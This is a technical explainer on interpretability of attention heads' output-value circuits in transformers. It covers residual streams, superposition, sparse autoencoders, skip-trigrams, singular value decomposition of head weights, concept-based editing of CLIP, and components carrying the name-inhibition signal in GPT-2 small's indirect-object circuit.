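# Sparse decomposition of attention output-value circuits: which features heads move between positions

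## What does an attention head move from one position to another?

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes information from one position in a text and adds it at another. If a model completes "Anna lent Tom her bike, and on Friday Tom gave it back to" with "Anna", some head has moved the name forward, because only attention heads move information between positions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, can usually see where a head takes information from, but it is harder to tell what information it takes. A matrix called the output-value circuit determines this, and a growing body of work tries to break the matrix into a manageable list of transfers, each of which turns one nameable property at the source into one nameable property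 at the destination.

### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. An embedding matrix W_E gives each token a vector of d numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions: first the outputs of the attention heads, then the output of a feed-forward network (an MLP), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U turns the running vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates and normalises these scores into probabilities for the next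 token.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones until some layer writes its negative. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the source of most of the vocabulary used here, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also point out that it has no privileged basis. Rotating every residual vector and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect an individual number in the vector, such as the 412th, to mean anything. Any meaning lies in directions, which researchers have to find.

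An attention layer contains several heads; GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has twelve per layer. Attention is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the result is the same as running each head separately and summing the outputs. Mathematically, then, researchers can study each head on its own, but only experiments can show whether behaviours divide neatly between heads.

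### Where to look and what to move

A head produces its output at a destination position i in three steps. It multiplies the residual vector x_j at each source position j by a value matrix W_V, which yields a much shorter value vector. It averages the value vectors, using attention weights A_ij that are never negative and sum to one over the positions up to and including i. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, which restores the full width, and the result goes into the residual stream at i. Matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so the three steps collapse into one line:

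h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The product W_OV = W_O W_V is the output-value (OV) circuit. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so the same matrix appears there as W_V W_O.) The attention weights come from two further matrices, for queries and keys:

A_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_h)

Here d_h is the width of the head's short vectors, and W_Qᵀ W_K is the query-key (QK) circuit. The vector at the destination, x_i, enters the calculation only through the attention weights. Two destinations that give a source the same weight therefore receive the same vector from it.

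A head as a whole is not a linear function of its input x, because its attention weights also depend on x through the softmax. It becomes linear once those weights are held constant. In a thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with the recorded patterns in place of the computed ones. On the second run, doubling the vector at a source position doubles what arrives from it. If x_j is the sum of two vectors a and b, then what arrives is A_ij W_OV a plus A_ij W_OV b, with no cross term. Any decomposition of the source vector into a sum therefore also decomposes the head's output into a sum, and all the decomposition methods in later sections depend on this.

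Before each read, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division is fixed and can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division complicates the analysis slightly because it depends on the vector itself, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable rescaling of whatever passes through. In practice, researchers hold the standard deviation fixed along with the attention pattern.

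*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK circuit as already legible, because anyone can plot an attention pattern, and the OV circuit as opaque. The claim about the OV circuit is easy to confirm, since inserting any rotation R after W_V and its inverse before W_O changes the coordinates of the value vector but not W_OV. The claim about the QK circuit seems too generous, because a plot shows where a head attended in one text but not why. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) object that earlier circuit work on learned features took the observed attention pattern as given and never explained it. Freezing attention also leaves the pattern unexplained.

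### The rank limit

W_V has d_h rows and d columns, and W_O has d rows and d_h columns. In GPT-2 small, d is 768 and d_h is 64, so the OV circuit is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries. Its rank is at most 64 because W_V first reduces each input to 64 numbers. W_V and W_O together have only 98,304 parameters.

The head's OV circuit maps at least 704 of the 768 dimensions at the source to zero, so a component of x_j in those dimensions contributes nothing, however much attention the position receives. At the destination, the head can write only to one fixed subspace of at most 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues put the usual ratio of head width to stream width between about 1/10 and 1/100, and observe that heads can therefore use separate subspaces and avoid interfering with each other. If one head has too few dimensions for a kind of transfer, a second head can use the same attention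 pattern, and they report that this sometimes happens.

If each property needed its own dimension, a head of width 64 could move at most 64 different properties.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

In this literature, a feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input, such as "this word is plural" or "this text is inside brackets". The definition is loose, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which uses three candidate definitions. On the linear view, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and each weight is the strength of that feature. If the directions had to be perpendicular, a 768-dimensional residual stream could hold at most 768 features.

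*Toy Models of Superposition* sets out to show that networks can represent more features than they have dimensions. In its simplest experiment, a small network had to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) at the output. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network represented more than two, which meant they could no longer all be at right angles. This is superposition, and it causes interference, where one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. Rare features are seldom active together, and the ReLU removes small errors, so the benefit of representing more features can outweigh the interference. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable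 Features in Language Models* (2023) makes the stronger claim that without high sparsity, interference cancels any gain. The toy results prove that superposition can happen, but *Toy Models of Superposition* itself says it is very unclear how far they apply to real networks.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard attempt to undo superposition in a trained model. An SAE consists of an encoder, which detects features, and a decoder, which stores one direction d_k for each. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use, the two parts are

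f(x) = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x ≈ b_d + Σ_k f_k(x) d_k

where W_e is the encoder's weight matrix and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total activation of the features, and the penalty drives most of the f_k to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 closely; they argue that its typical feature is interpretable. Working out 4,096 numbers from 512 is hopeless in general, and becomes possible only because nearly all of the 4,096 are zero at any one time. They take no position on whether a model is in some deep sense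 made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description. Every feature-level account of a head inherits that uncertainty.

The link to attention heads is short. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained SAEs on everything that writes into the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Leaving the offsets aside, write the source vector as a sum of features plus a remainder ε_j that the dictionary misses. By linearity the head's output is then

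h_i = Σ_j A_ij (Σ_k f_k(x_j) W_OV d_k + W_OV ε_j)

Feature k always arrives as the same vector, W_OV d_k, scaled by how active the feature is and how much attention its position gets. Ge and colleagues studied a sentence in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", a feature becomes active that makes "M" more likely as the next token. A single "M" feature at the earlier "M" supplied 35.0% of that feature's activation, seven related features supplied another 33.0%, and most of this came through one head. So in this case we can say fairly precisely what the head moved, apart from a long tail of smaller contributions.

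### Skip-trigrams

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had an answer before anyone trained dictionaries for the purpose, because they used a dictionary that needs no training: the vocabulary. Take a model with a single attention layer and no MLP. The vector that a head reads is then just a token's embedding (position enters only the queries and keys), and what it writes goes straight to the unembedding. Multiplying out the whole path gives the expanded OV matrix

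W_U W_OV W_E

which has one column for every source token and one row for every possible next token. The entry in column A and row C is the amount that the head adds to the logit of C when it gives A its full attention. A second table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, scores how strongly each present token B attends to each earlier token A. Reading the two together yields a skip-trigram, [A] … [B] → C: A occurred earlier, B is here now, and C becomes more likely.

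In one published example, Israel … K → nes, a "K" with "Israel" earlier in the text raises the probability of "nes", as in "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Many of the large entries represent copying, where an earlier token raises its own probability. Some heads handle an oddity of tokenisation, in which " Ralph" with a space in front is one token but "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and predicts "alph".

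With a vocabulary of 50,000, the expanded OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare the result to "a giant pile of cards". The matrix has more structure than its size suggests, because expanding it does not raise its rank. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) bounds the rank of the full vocabulary-by-vocabulary table by the head's value width, so a 64-wide head cannot set its 50,000 columns independently. The tables also don't fully describe the model. Softmax divides attention among all the tokens in the context, so B gives less weight to A when the context also contains a token with a higher attention score, and a list of triples does not include this effect.

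Another defect is what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigram "bugs". A head adds to C the product of the attention, which depends on A and B, and the OV entry, which depends on A and C. Neither factor depends on both B and C. Their example is a head that supports both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 and "at" with weight 0.5, and that the column for "keep" adds 2 to "mind" and 3 to "bay" at full attention.

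| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| at | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The head now raises "keep in bay" more than "keep in mind". Different numbers would change the sizes of these effects but wouldn't remove the problem. The head would contribute zero to "keep in bay" only if "in" stopped attending to "keep" or "keep" stopped raising "bay", and either change would also remove the head's contribution to a phrase the model needs to predict. The direct path from "in" to the output, which bypasses the heads, could lower "bay", but it would do so whether or not "keep" came before.

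Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models, but did not establish how much the errors hurt performance or how far they persist in larger models. Adding heads can correct them. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model in which the second head cancels the first head's output wherever the source token is the wrong one. Such arrangements are one reason for the attention superposition hypothesis, which holds that one behaviour is spread over several heads. Friedman and colleagues keep the skip-trigram form but replace the tokens with learned features.

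### Three meanings of "sparse"

Papers on this subject use the word "sparse" for three different counts.

The number of features active at once is usually reported as L0, the average count per token. It depends on the text and on the dictionary. Because the sparse autoencoder's training penalty forces this number down, a low L0 is weak evidence of what any head does.

A decomposition can also be sparse in the number of non-zero weights between features. To measure this, one computes the weight through W_OV from every source feature to every destination feature and finds what fraction of the resulting table is zero. Ordinary SAE training does not push these weights towards zero, and superposition makes many of them non-zero, because directions that are not perpendicular pick up small weights between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025)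 describes such weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model in general. On a single text, most features are inactive, so most of these stray weights multiply zero, but the full table includes all of them.

We can also count the dimensions a head moves. A head of width 64 may in practice move information along three directions and very little along the rest. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that a tag for a token's place in an ordering is compact in this way, occupying a specific low-rank subspace of the residual stream.

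These counts can differ widely for the same head. Suppose a head reads a single direction r and writes a single direction w, so that W_OV = w rᵀ. The weight from one feature to another is then the source feature's overlap with r times the destination feature's overlap with w. If the dictionary's features are not exactly orthogonal, hardly any overlap is zero, so a head that moves one dimension can have a table with no zero entries. By contrast, a head that copies 64 orthogonal features, each to itself, has only 64 non-zero entries out of 4,096 in its table for those features, but it uses all of its dimensions. Either head might receive ten active features on a given token, or two hundred. Of the three counts, only the number of dimensions can be computed from the weights of W_OV without a dictionary.

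## What does singular value decomposition show about an output-value circuit?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard factorisation from linear algebra that needs only the head's weights. It splits W_OV into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly the head maps one to the other. Researchers began applying it to attention heads in 2022, hoping that each pair would represent a recognisable concept, such as cities or currencies. In heads near the end of a model, the pairs often seem to do this, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the directions are interpreted, and the usual method is weak.

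### Detect, write, strength

SVD rewrites the output-value circuit as a sum of simple terms:

W_OV = Σ_k σ_k w_k r_kᵀ

Here r_k is the k-th read direction, w_k is the matching write direction, and σ_k is the non-negative singular value. The sum has at most d_h terms (64 in GPT-2 small), ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. All the directions have length one. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions, but a read direction can be at any angle to its matching write direction.

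Feeding in a source vector x_j shows what a term does. The head's contribution from source position j to destination i is

A_ij W_OV x_j = A_ij Σ_k σ_k (r_kᵀ x_j) w_k

The dot product r_kᵀ x_j measures how much of the k-th read direction the source vector contains. The head adds w_k at the destination, scaled by the product of this dot product, σ_k and the attention weight. For example, if σ_k is 3, the dot product is 2 and the attention weight is 0.5, the head adds 3 times w_k. The terms σ_k w_k r_kᵀ sum to W_OV exactly. Because the read directions are perpendicular, an input along one of them activates only the corresponding component.

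Keeping only the m terms with the largest singular values gives the rank-m matrix closest to W_OV, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. A head with two large singular values and 62 tiny ones is therefore close to a two-dimensional map. But this measure treats every input direction as equally likely, and real residual vectors are not spread out evenly. A component with a modest singular value may contribute more to the head's output than the top one if ordinary text often produces vectors that line up with its read direction.

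Nobody needs to form the full 768 × 768 matrix to get these numbers. W_O is tall and thin, so one can factor it as Q_O R_O, where the 64 columns of Q_O are perpendicular unit vectors and R_O is only 64 × 64. The same factorisation of W_Vᵀ gives Q_V R_V. Then

W_OV = Q_O (R_O R_Vᵀ) Q_Vᵀ

and only the 64 × 64 matrix in the middle needs decomposing. Multiplying its left singular vectors by Q_O gives the write directions, and multiplying its right singular vectors by Q_V gives the read directions. Ignoring constant factors, this takes a few million multiplications per head instead of about 450 million. *six and a half intuitions for svd*, a tutorial, calls SVD the perfect tool for matrices this large and this low in rank. It is certainly an efficient one, but efficiency gives no reason to expect that the pieces will be meaningful.

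The decomposition does not fix the sign of a component, since flipping the signs of w_k and r_k together leaves their product unchanged. Interpreting a component therefore means looking at both directions. A source vector with a positive dot product with r_k makes the head write w_k, and one with a negative dot product makes it write −w_k. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, for example, words for fire lie at one end of a write direction and words for ice at the other.

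Equal singular values cause a worse ambiguity. The head in the earlier example copies 64 orthogonal features, each to itself, and all its singular values are equal. The 64 features are therefore one valid set of read directions, but so is any rotation of them, including rotations in which every direction blends many features. When singular values are close but not equal, a small change to the weights can heavily mix the corresponding directions.

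This report uses column vectors, so the left singular vectors of W_OV are the write directions and the right singular vectors are the read directions. Most papers on this subject use row vectors instead, so their "right singular vectors" are the write directions.

### Turning directions into word lists

A write direction is a list of several hundred numbers with no labels. Researchers interpret it by comparing it with something labeled, most obviously the model's vocabulary.

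One first folds the learned scale of layer normalisation into W_V and computes the decomposition. Multiplying a write direction by the unembedding, W_U w_k, then gives one score per token. The score is what a unit of w_k would add to that token's logit, ignoring any response from later layers and the final normalisation. Sorting the scores and keeping the top ten or so gives a list such as "Queensland, Sydney, Australian". For a read direction, one sorts the tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with that direction, W_Eᵀ r_k. The top tokens are those whose embeddings would trigger the component most strongly. One then checks, by hand or with another language model, whether the lists have a theme.

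This procedure is closely related to the expanded OV matrix, the table of every source token against every output token:

W_U W_OV W_E = Σ_k σ_k (W_U w_k)(W_Eᵀ r_k)ᵀ

Each component contributes the product of two lists of scores, one for the source tokens and one for the output tokens. The table's 2.5 billion entries come from 64 pairs of lists, or 6.4 million numbers. However, a component links every token on its source list to every token on its output list. A single component therefore cannot express "Israel raises Knesset, France raises Assemblée" without also linking Israel to Assemblée and France to Knesset, and other components have to cancel those extra links.

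Write lists are more reliable for heads in late layers, and read lists for heads in early layers. A write list describes a real effect on the output, but only along the direct path, which skips all later layers. That path leaves out little for a head in the last layer but almost the whole model for a head in the first. A read list compares a read direction with token embeddings, which is reasonable in the first layer because the residual stream holds little else there. By the last layer, every earlier layer has added its output, and a head may well be reading something that no token's embedding contains.

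### What the lists showed in language models

Beren Millidge and Sid Black published this procedure in 2022. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) reports that they examined only the write side, found singular vectors easier to interpret than the matrix's rows and columns, and found heads in which most write directions related to a single topic.

For example, in a layer 22 head of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, separate write directions favour words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. The first and strongest component is often uninformative, favouring only very common tokens such as "the" and the comma. Earlier layers have fewer readable directions. The figure of 70 to 80 per cent readable directions in the GPT-2 family comes from counts on MLP matrices. For OV circuits, the evidence at that time consisted of examples.

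Molina examined every head in layers 0, 5 and 11 of GPT-2 small, looking at both the read and write sides of each component. Layer 0 had no interpretable heads, and layer 5 had one, whose components concerned politics and chemistry. In layer 11, the last layer, nine of the twelve heads were interpretable. One dealt with gendered words, one with place names, one with first and last names, one with letters and numbers, and several with punctuation, formatting or word endings. Another had work-related pairs, such as "Dairy" to "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture), "engine" to "drivers" and "trading" to "Sales". In one head the read and write lists were nearly the same, as expected of a head that copies.

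The survey is useful because it lists the heads that failed as well as those that worked. But Molina had to choose a sign for every component, and kept the one whose write direction had the largest dot product with any token embedding. This keeps the direction that looks most like a word and discards its opposite, although the head can write either. The rule biases the survey towards readable results, and even so, those results came almost entirely from the last layer.

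Molina also ran a cruder test, passing the 100 most common English nouns through each head's whole OV circuit, adding the result to the noun's own embedding, and looking up the nearest tokens. Layer 0 looked quite different in this test. Most of its heads seemed to preserve the noun; for example, "time" came back as "time" and "Time". But the sum already included the noun's embedding, so a head that added very little would also have seemed to preserve it. At layer 11, most heads sent the nouns to seemingly arbitrary tokens. The heads with the largest outputs promoted common tokens like "the" and "and", so output size was again a poor guide to meaning.

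In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) studied which parts of Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, matter for which kinds of text. For 1,000 sentences from each of several domains, they estimated how much each head contributed to the residual stream, and found heads that mattered for code or for non-English text but little otherwise. They then used SVD to decompose some of those heads and listed what the write directions promote.

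The lists matched the heads' domains. One code head had separate components for Apple's platforms ("iOS", "Xcode", "iPhone"), Java and Android. Another had a component consisting almost entirely of forms of the word "return", including a Chinese character with that meaning. A head active on non-English text had one component for fragments in Cyrillic, Chinese and Japanese script and another for French and Italian words. Another such head promoted Australian place names through one component, and pieces of "Philippines", "Indonesia" and "Malaysia" along with the pound sign through another.

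This is better evidence than a readable list alone, because the researchers chose the heads by when they are active, and the lists then matched that choice. However, Ferrando and Voita show a small sample of four heads, with two to four components from each, and not all of the lists are coherent. One of the code lists mixes "functions", "junit" and "API" with "rola" and "abhäng", the start of the German word for "dependent".

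### Describing directions by concepts

Researchers are still interested in reading weights directly, partly because the alternative, training dictionaries such as sparse autoencoders, takes a lot of computation. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* raises this objection and adds that the dictionaries only approximate the model, though it decomposes MLP weights rather than attention heads. The most thorough recent application of SVD to value-output matrices concerns images. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) studies CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and text into a shared space where a picture and its caption end up close together.

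CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that cuts a picture into patches, treats them as tokens, and collects the result in an extra summary token. Its heads have OV circuits like those of a language model, but a direction in the shared image-text space can be labeled by comparing it with the text vector of any phrase, not only with word fragments from a vocabulary. Gentile and colleagues take their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of 1.35 million concepts.

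Their main model, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, and every OV circuit has rank 64. They decompose all the heads in the last four layers, which yields 4,096 components, and focus on the write directions. They map each write direction into the shared space using the model's final normalisation and projection. Images and texts occupy slightly different regions of that space, so they subtract the average image vector from the write directions and the average text vector from the concepts. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a dataset of 12 million captioned images, so the method is not entirely "data-free", as the paper's subtitle claims.

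Next comes the description. Listing the nearest phrases can mislead, they argue, because a direction for "a red apple" would come out as "red" or as "apple" if the list has no exact match. They therefore approximate each direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. Their algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), picks one concept at a time. At each step it gives every candidate concept γ the score

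⟨residual, γ⟩ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen)

where the residual is the part of the direction that the chosen concepts do not yet explain. It adds the highest scorer, refits all the weights, computes the new residual and repeats until it has K concepts. Setting λ to zero gives an established method that cares only about reconstruction. A larger λ makes the algorithm prefer concepts that belong together.

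With K = 5 and λ = 0.3, one component of a head in the last layer is described by "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". A component of a head two layers earlier is described by "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california". A component one layer before that is about pairs ("two girls", "comedy duos", "two credit cards"). Whole heads often have a single theme, such as colours, materials, people, places or letters of the alphabet. Gentile and colleagues found comparable heads in three other CLIP-type models of different sizes and designs.

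Gentile and colleagues also describe read directions, but these results are less clear than the summary suggests. In the colour head, one component reads yellow and writes blue, and another reads orange and writes purple. They count these components as semantically aligned because both sides are colours. This is a much weaker finding than a head that detects a colour and passes it on. Taken literally, the labels imply that the head swaps colours. Some labels also fit their components only loosely. The component labelled "glass" to "paper" has "nanotherapeutics" and "vodka luges" on its read side and "uncensorship" on its write side.

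Gentile and colleagues score the descriptions on fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one rebuilt from its concepts. Coherence is how well the concepts belong together, as rated from 1 to 5 by the language model GPT-5-mini. Taking the nearest concepts scored high on coherence but low on fidelity, and adding more concepts hardly helped. Pure reconstruction scored high on fidelity but low on coherence. COMP fell in between, with a better balance than either. No method rebuilt all the directions perfectly, even with 50 concepts, and both scores were higher in later layers. Replacing the last layer's write directions with their reconstructions barely reduced accuracy on several image classification benchmarks.

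The coherence score is somewhat suspect because COMP selects concepts partly for their similarity to each other, and the judge then scores them on that similarity. With 1.35 million phrases to choose from, COMP could probably assemble a fairly coherent set even for a meaningless direction. The comparison covers three ways of describing the same singular vectors but has no control using random directions, so the score cannot establish that singular vectors are especially easy to describe. GPT-5-mini also rated how well the images most similar to a direction matched its description, and the high scores in all four layers provide a partial check.

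### Editing by description

The edits are the best evidence in the study because they include a random control. If the descriptions are accurate, someone should be able to use them alone to choose which components to edit.

The main test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds shown against the wrong kind of background, where a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini rated the descriptions of all 4,096 components for how strongly they concerned backgrounds or locations. Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to zero for every component rated 3 or more out of 5. As a control, they removed the same number of components at random, five times. In a second experiment, they scaled components up or down according to how close their concepts were to the concepts relevant to a classification task, with random scaling as the control.

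| Test (accuracy, %) | Unedited | Random edit | Edit chosen by description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flower species | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft types | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is large, and the random edits made performance slightly worse, so the descriptions clearly carry information about what the components do. Rescaling helped in every case, but never by more than one percentage point.

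Gentile and colleagues also ran the Waterbirds test with TextSpan, an earlier method that describes each head as a whole from its outputs on real images. Removing entire heads on that basis raised worst-group accuracy by 20.1 points, to 68.0 per cent, compared with a gain of 22.7 points from editing single components. This complicates the case for singular vectors, because most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which heads deal with backgrounds, and splitting each head into 64 directions adds a little more.

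A third edit tried to make CLIP return safe material when the query is violent or sexual. It set the singular values of components strongly related to such content to zero, and those of moderately related components to −1, which was meant to reverse their effect. Gentile and colleagues report an improvement, but it is very small. The success rate rose from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for unsafe text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for unsafe images. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reaches 46.3 and 62.3 per cent. The edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the original CLIP.

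They also found that training CLIP further on a narrow task moved the heads' write directions very little. When they applied SVD to the difference between the old and new matrices, however, most of the resulting directions matched the subject of the new training. For example, "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" appeared after training on flower species.

### How much is a readable list worth?

Even a meaningless direction has ten top-scoring tokens out of 50,000, and people are good at finding themes in short lists, so the lists should at least be compared with ones from random directions. In the early work on GPT-2, the same procedure applied to random Gaussian matrices gave lists with no visible theme. This rules out the simplest concern, that the vocabulary is so clustered that any direction looks meaningful.

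Top-ten lists can also look coherent while covering only a small part of a direction. In CLIP, taking the nearest labels, the same procedure used on the language models, gave high coherence but poor fidelity. The numbers may differ in a language model, but a list of ten Australian place names does not show that the direction is mostly about Australia.

The lists also depend on normalisation conventions, so two researchers can get different lists from the same weights. Molina found that the longest token embeddings in GPT-2 belong to unusual tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and the shortest to "at", "in" and "on". Dot products grow with vector length, so using the raw embeddings favours rare tokens. Including the final layer's learned scale and offset puts "the", the comma and "and" at the top.

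One can also compare singular values with those expected by chance, which avoids having to judge lists of words. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) does this for individual weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, using the Marchenko–Pastur law, a formula for the singular values of a large random matrix. Some types of matrix depart substantially from the law, while others stay close to their random initialization. These departures can indicate where training has changed a matrix. The method does not carry over directly to W_OV, which is a product of two weight matrices and would need a different formula.

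Even the Gaussian control is too easy to beat, because it compares a trained head with random values that come from no head. The top five components of CLIP's colour head, for example, all write colours. If the whole subspace that head can write to is about colour, nearly any direction in it will be close to colour words, including directions drawn at random. A more informative control would keep the head's subspace, randomly rotate the 64 write directions within it, and list the tokens or concepts again. If the rotated lists were just as readable, SVD would have found the head's subject but not its parts. Molina, Ferrando and Voita, and Gentile and colleagues do not report this test, and the small margin over whole-head removal on Waterbirds is a reason to run it. Causal tests address the same problem by intervening on single directions while a language model runs and measuring how its behaviour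 changes.

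## Do singular directions match the features that heads move?

A component with a readable word list may still not be a feature, because SVD uses no information about which properties of the text a model represents. Small examples show that singular directions can differ completely from features. But experiments on GPT-2 small have found single components that carry single signals, and recent theory explains why training might produce them. A match seems plausible for a head that moves a few signals of different strengths, but there is much less reason to expect one when a head copies many things equally well.

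### The case against

Singular directions are perpendicular, and features need not be. Suppose a head reads two features a and b (vectors of length one) and writes two perpendicular directions a′ and b′ in response, with strengths s and t:

W_OV = s a′aᵀ + t b′bᵀ

If a and b are perpendicular, this is already an SVD. If they instead have a dot product of 0.1, they are about 6 degrees from perpendicular, and the result depends on the strengths s and t. When s and t are equal, the top component reads a + b and writes a′ + b′, and the second reads a − b and writes a′ − b′, so neither matches a feature. When s is three times t, the read directions are within 7 degrees of a and b. A small overlap therefore mixes the features much more when their strengths are close. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, accept that several features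 can match the singular vectors of one head only if those features are nearly perpendicular to each other.

A head may also have too few components to have a separate one for each feature it moves. It has only 64, while the sparse autoencoders that Franco and colleagues use as a stand-in for GPT-2 small's features have 24,576 directions per layer.

The ambiguity of equal singular values, mentioned earlier, is easiest to see in a head that copies a plane. It reads a "plural" direction e₁ and a "French" direction e₂, and writes each one back unchanged:

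W_OV = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ

Rotate the pair by any angle θ:

r₁ = cos θ e₁ + sin θ e₂

r₂ = −sin θ e₁ + cos θ e₂

In the sum r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ, the terms that mix e₁ with e₂ cancel, and the remaining coefficients are cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. The sum therefore equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, so r₁ and r₂ are as valid a set of singular directions as e₁ and e₂. At 45 degrees, one component copies "plural plus French" and the other copies "French minus plural". Identifying the plural direction takes information from outside this matrix, such as which combinations occur in real text or which directions later layers read.

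Deleting the "plural plus French" component would disturb the transfer of both properties and probably change the model's behaviour, even though the component matches neither. A causal effect alone is therefore weak evidence that a component matches a feature. The evidence is stronger when one component accounts for most of the effect and the other 63 account for little, because a random split of the head would usually spread a one-dimensional signal over many components.

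### A signal that fits in one component

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for this concentration in a circuit that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), with prompts like the sentence about Anna, Tom and the bike. Two names appear, one is repeated, and the model should answer with the other. Head 9.9, a mover head in layer 9, copies a name to the output. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal through their OV circuits. The mover head's queries read this signal, which makes the head attend less to the repeated name.

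To find the part of an inhibition head's output that the mover head responds to, Merullo and colleagues began with the composition score, a measure from the original framework for transformer circuits. It multiplies the two heads' matrices and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the factors, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On whole heads the score was mostly noise, and pairs that interact did not reliably outscore random pairs. For a single component with write direction w_k, the score reduces to

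‖W_Kᵀ W_Q w_k‖ / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖

where W_Q and W_K belong to the later head. The singular value has dropped out, and what remains is how strongly the later head responds to that one direction in its query. Squaring the whole-head score gives an average of the squared component scores, weighted by the squared singular values, which explains why one strong channel among 64 is easy to miss.

The scores were much clearer when split this way. Component 8.6.2 (layer 8, head 6, component 2) scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. If the mover head read one direction and the split were random, the best of 64 components would typically score about three standard deviations above the average. The result is therefore better than chance, but by less than it first seems. The other inhibition heads each had a dominant component too. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, connected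 to the inhibition heads through two components.

Merullo and colleagues then deleted components one at a time by setting their singular values to zero. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Deleting the top-scoring component of an inhibition head generally cut this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though head 7.3 was an exception. The cuts are modest, but three other heads were still sending the same signal.

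A second intervention replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with multiples of the write direction of component 8.10.1, on 100 prompts with the correct name first and 100 with the repeated name first. Changing the multiple in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name, and changing it in the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was correct. The replacement vector came from the weights, so it contained no information from the prompt. The component therefore carries a position rather than a name. Random heads and components outside the channel did not have this effect.

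Interventions on small subspaces can mislead, because a direction can change a model's output through a route the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues addressed this by swapping the values of the inhibition components between matched prompts. The swap removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference between the two names and changed the answer 35 per cent of the time. On the same two measures, they cite earlier results of −8 and 0 per cent for a baseline, and 111.5 and 45.1 per cent for a direction that other researchers had trained for this task. The directions read off the weights came fairly close to the trained one, so their match with the signal is probably not accidental.

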